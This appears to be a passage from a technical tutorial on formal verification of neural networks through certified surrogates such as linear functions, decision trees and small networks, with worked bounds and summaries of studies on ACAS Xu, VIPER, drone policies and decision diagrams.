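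Proving an upper limit on N requires only an upper bound on N − g, and proving a lower limit requires only an upper bound on g − N. The surrogate x1 + x2 − 1 never exceeds N on the square, so any lower limit it meets also holds for N without an added margin.

Some requirements need a larger margin. If every score of g is within ε of the matching score of N, a class must lead by more than 2ε in g to guarantee that it also leads in N, because its own score can be ε lower in N and a rival's score ε higher. If raising a feature never lowers g, raising it can lower N by at most 2ε. The certificate doesn't bound the difference between the slopes of g and N. The surrogate 0.75(x1 + x2) − 0.6875 has a slope of 0.75 in each feature, while N's slope is 0 on one part of the square and 1 on the other. The weights of a certified linear surrogate therefore don't show how the network responds to a small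 change in one feature.

Label agreement is simpler to use. If g and N choose the same label at every point of R, any requirement on labels alone that g meets over R is also met by N, with no margin needed. This includes requirements that compare two inputs in R, such as "changing the applicant's sex never changes the decision". The conclusion is weaker with a margin band of width η, because N may still reject some applicants in a box where g accepts them all, but only with a margin of at most η.

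### How much work the rule saves

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression*, tested the rule on 27 of the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units, and each surrogate had two hidden layers of 10. To find ε, they combined each network and its surrogate into one network that outputs the difference between the two, and bounded that difference. They then enlarged the set of forbidden outputs by ε and checked whether the surrogate could reach it.

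The method proved 18 of the 27 networks safe and left nine undecided. Direct verification showed that six of the nine were safe and three unsafe. For the six safe ones, ε was too large for the method to prove safety, ranging from 0.037 to 0.184, compared with at most 0.025 for the 18 it proved safe.

Checking all the small networks took 13 seconds, while checking the originals took 37 minutes. But the nine undecided networks accounted for 80% of that time, so a user who then checks them directly saves only about a fifth of it. These figures also seem to leave out the calculation of ε, which requires analysing the large network. The approach is more attractive when the same ε can be reused for many requirements over the same region.

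### Controllers that act repeatedly

The transfer rule covers a single output. When a controller acts repeatedly, small differences can accumulate until the machine leaves the certified region.

Suppose g and N control two copies of a machine from the same starting state, and an error of ε in the action moves the next state by at most ε. Suppose also that, under g's control, two states a distance d apart lead to states at most Ld apart. If the copies are d apart now, they are then at most Ld + ε apart after the next step. After T steps the distance is at most

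ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

With ε = 0.01, this never exceeds 0.02 if L = 0.5. After 50 steps, it reaches 0.5 if L = 1 and 11.6 if L = 1.1.

Each step of this argument uses the certificate at the state N's copy has reached, so that state must lie in R. The user can check this by drawing a tube around g's path, with the bound above as its radius at each step. If the whole tube lies in R, then N's copy stays in the tube and the certificate applies at every step. If the tube also avoids every unsafe state, N is safe for those T steps.

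This calculation fails for a decision tree. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) points out that a tree can choose very different actions in two similar states, so it may have no finite Lipschitz constant L. A tree surrogate must instead assign the same label as the network in every state it can reach.

*Reachability analysis* tracks a whole set of possible states instead of a single path. ReachNN, described by Huang and colleagues, combines it with a polynomial surrogate and an error interval:

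1. Start with the set of states the machine may be in.
2. Build a polynomial P and an error bound ε that hold for the network on that set.
3. Use a model of the machine to enclose every state it can reach by the next control step if the action is P(x) plus any number from −ε to ε.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new set.

The tool builds a new certificate for each set of states, so the machine can't leave the certified region. The polynomial also records how the action depends on the state, which a plain interval does not. For example, suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the next state is x + u, and the network's action u is always within 0.01 of −0.5x. An interval method keeps only the range of u, from −0.51 to 0.51, so it allows next states up to 1.51 from zero. With the polynomial, the next state is within 0.01 of 0.5x, so it is at most 0.51 from zero. After five steps, the limit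 is 7.7 with the interval method and 0.05 with the polynomial.

### Running the tree instead of the network

A user who runs the surrogate instead of the network doesn't need the two to agree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a network that plays a game or controls a machine. The tree then replaces the network.

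A tree trained only on states that the network visits may perform badly after its first mistake, because the mistake can lead to states it wasn't trained on. VIPER therefore runs the current tree, records the states it reaches, labels them with the network's actions and trains a new tree on all the data collected so far. It also samples a state more often when the worst action there would lose more reward. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and matched the networks' perfect scores.

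The weighting matters because sampled fidelity can be a poor guide to performance. Bastani and colleagues construct a problem in which the network earns a reward of T. One simple policy disagrees with the network on a share of steps that shrinks like 1/T but earns nothing, while another disagrees on a fixed share of steps and earns almost T.

For a simplified version of the game Pong, they tried to prove that the tree never loses. Five numbers describe the state, giving the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. They only needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies to the next return. Both the game and the tree are piecewise linear, so a solver can check the negated claim as a formula. The solver found a counterexample, and making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem.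 For a cart that balances a pole, they proposed a similar safety check over the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics.

These proofs depend on the model of the game or machine. Schilling and colleagues note that checking only at separate time steps can miss a brief violation between them. Their method follows sets of states through continuous time and splits a set whenever it crosses one of the tree's thresholds. They verified trees that imitate networks for several control problems, including a quadrotor, but these proofs, too, cover only the trees.

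### Verifying the tree but running the network

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) verified decision trees but wanted to draw conclusions about the original networks. In their main experiment, networks steer five drones on a 20 by 20 grid. The drones exchange short messages and have up to 200 steps to capture three targets.

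Each drone's tree had about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15 and matched the network on 97.9% of 20,000 held-out decisions. At depth 20, the trees had about 4,200 internal nodes and matched on 98.3%. The researchers translated the depth-15 trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events, and checked 18 requirements. The trees met 16, including all five safety requirements. The estimated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. Drones following the trees captured all three targets in only 43.8% of runs, short of the required 50%, and also failed a requirement for dividing up roles.

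To support the step from the trees to the networks, the researchers simulated the networks for 10,000 runs.

| Event | Trees, by PRISM | Networks, by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the grid | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Keeping the minimum distance throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Capturing all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The difference is at most 0.6 percentage points for the three safety results in the table and about 4 for the two capture results. The location of the disagreements helps explain this. Only 7% of them occurred when another drone was within two cells, while 68% occurred where at least three drones were within communication range.

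Sampled fidelity could not have justified the transfer. If a tree matches its network on 97.9% of decisions and disagreements are independent, the probability that a drone completes 200 steps without a disagreement is 0.979²⁰⁰, or about 1.4%. The probability that all five drones do so is below one in a billion. In practice disagreements cluster, so both probabilities are probably higher.

Farooq and Iqbal also give a worst-case bound that doesn't assume independence. The tree and the network behave identically until their first disagreement, and the probability of a disagreement within H steps is at most H times the probability per step. The bound on the collision probability is therefore 0.3% + 200 × 2.1%, or about 420%, which is useless. Keeping this bound within the 1% limit would require disagreement on at most 0.0035% of decisions. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence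 would take about 86,000 independent decisions without a disagreement.

Simulation was a reasonable choice because the researchers considered direct verification of several communicating networks intractable, and their worst-case bound was too weak to use. They also state that their bounds aren't provably conservative. The simulation gives more direct evidence about the networks than the trees do, and its estimate of the collision rate has a 95% interval of only ±0.09 points. However, it covers drones that start at random positions. Drones that start in a tight cluster, or at positions an adversary chooses, could behave differently.

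A certified surrogate would replace the simulation with a proof of label agreement on every state the drones can reach. The networks came from a recurrent training method, so their actions may depend on earlier observations, and the proof would have to cover that memory too. Even with the proof, the PRISM model would still be approximate, because it replaces some of the trees' decisions with random actions and describes neighbouring drones with probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated runs.

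| Example | Model verified | Model in use | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | tree | tree | none needed |
| Farooq and Iqbal | trees | networks | simulated runs |
| Xiang and Shao | small network | large network | proved ε |

### Counting the inputs that agree

When the extracted model and the network disagree on part of the region, decision diagrams can measure the exact size of that part for binarized networks with yes-or-no inputs. BDD4BNN, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, builds one diagram per class, which outputs 1 on exactly the inputs in the region that the network assigns to that class. A program can then count those inputs without listing them, by working up from the outputs at the bottom of the diagram.

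Zhang and colleagues use the counts to find how many altered images a network misclassifies. A user can also use the same diagrams to compare the network with a surrogate. The user converts the surrogate into diagrams with the same feature order, combines the two sets into one diagram that outputs 1 wherever the labels match, and counts the inputs for which it outputs 1. For example, suppose a unit outputs 1 if at least two of its three inputs are 1, and the surrogate outputs 1 if the first input is 1. They disagree only when the second and third inputs equal each other but differ from the first. This happens for two of the eight possible inputs, so agreement is exactly 75%.

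The method can cover large sets of inputs. For one network with 784 input pixels, about 15.7 billion images differ from a given image in at most four pixels. Building the diagrams for such a region took less than 7 seconds on average. Across eight networks and ten images, BDD4BNN finished all 80 cases when up to four pixels could differ, 75 when up to five could and 48 when up to six could. An earlier tool that estimates the counts was 5 to 1,340 times slower, and 26 of its 115 estimates fell outside its own error limits.

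These counts treat every input as equally likely. If the user has a probability for each feature and the features are independent, the program can add up probabilities instead. The user can also use the combined diagram to check whether the surrogate agrees with the network on a particular input.

### Using the network where the surrogate has no certificate

A tree can carry the same information by marking each leaf the solver has proved. If an input reaches a marked leaf, the system uses the tree's answer. Otherwise, it runs the network. The combined system gives the network's label on every input in R, because the certificate guarantees that the tree agrees with the network on the marked leaves.

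For N, the tree with seven rounds of quartering covers 99.2% of the unit square, and the network handles the other 0.8%. The tree can cover a smaller share of real cases. If all applicants are spread evenly over the band where |N(x)| is at most 0.05, it covers only about 92% of them.

A partial certificate can also prove requirements about the whole network. The user checks the tree's answer on the marked leaves and assumes that any answer is possible on the others. Suppose the requirement is that N gives label 0 whenever x1 + x2 is at most 0.9. Every undecided square in the seven-round tree has x1 + x2 above 0.99, so the requirement applies only within marked leaves, and the tree's answers there prove it. For a controller, the user can assume that the machine might take any available action in an unmarked leaf. If the machine stays safe whichever actions it takes there, it is safe under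 the network.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* describes a similar arrangement in which the networks are surrogates for a lookup table of about 4 gigabytes, which is too large for most aircraft computers. The researchers divided the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the networks choose only advice that the table gives in the same box. Where the proof fails, the aircraft uses a stored extract of the table. For one design, the list of failed boxes took up 4.1 kilobytes, or about 170 boxes at 24 bytes each. The verification took about two days. It assumed one fixed speed for each aircraft, so it doesn't prove agreement at other speeds.

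### Building partial coverage into the model

In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, Brassart and Simon (2025) propose training the model so that small parts of it make most of the decisions. Their model consists of a large network and one or more small *approximators*. Each of these networks outputs 0 or 1, and the model outputs the largest value, so it outputs 1 whenever any approximator does. If that approximator is small enough to convert into a decision diagram, it can explain the decision exactly.

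Coverage here is the share of the model's positive predictions that an approximator also makes. The table gives results for models whose approximators were trained first.

| Data set | Coverage, one approximator | Negative cases wrongly accepted | Coverage, three approximators | Negative cases wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 94% | 26% | 97% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 87% | 32% | 97% | 26% |
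| Titanic survival | 80% | 15% | 95% | 23% |
| Compas reoffending | 75% | 28% | 87% | 36% |

The large network can't correct an approximator that wrongly answers 1. Models with three approximators scored at most 0.03 below ordinary networks on F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases. The coverage figures also don't guarantee that the conversion is practical. Converting a network with one hidden layer of 10 units into a diagram took 0.02 seconds with 5 inputs and 45 minutes with 25, and the Adult data have 113 inputs.

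This method produces a new model and does not verify an existing one. Brassart and Simon suggest imitating existing networks as future work. This would require proving that whenever the approximator answers 1, the original network does too. Taking the larger of the two answers would then never change the original network's decision. For N, the rule "answer 1 if both inputs exceed 0.5" meets this condition and covers half of the area with label 1. The proposal covers only positive decisions, so a rejected loan applicant would still get no verified explanation.

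### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor who receives a certificate should be able to tell exactly what it proves and repeat the check. This requires six pieces of information:

1. **The region**, written so that a program can test whether an input belongs to it. The assessor also needs to know how many real inputs fall outside it and how the system handles them.
2. **The claim**, as a formula. It should give ε in the units of the output, or the width of any margin band, and say how the models break ties. "98% fidelity" isn't enough.
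3. **The tool and its version**, with the settings, the time limit and the result for each leaf. Time-outs should appear as unproved. If the tool can write a proof that a separate program can check, the assessor should ask for that too.
4. **The numerical assumptions**, especially whether the proof models rounding in the deployed network. *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* proposes rounding the inputs to a grid before they reach the network. With few features, the assessor can then run the deployed code on every possible input. For the unit square with steps of 0.01, that means 10,201 inputs.
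5. **The coverage**, with a clear statement of what it is a share of. The figures of 99.2% for the example tree and 94% for the Adult data aren't comparable, because the first is a share of the region's area and the second a share of positive predictions.
6. **The exact network file**, together with the surrogate and the preprocessing code. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network may lose a verified property when engineers store its weights with fewer bits. Retraining can have the same effect, so a changed file needs a new check. The certificate should include a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that almost certainly changes if the file does. The assessor can then compute the hashes of the deployed files and compare them with those in the certificate.
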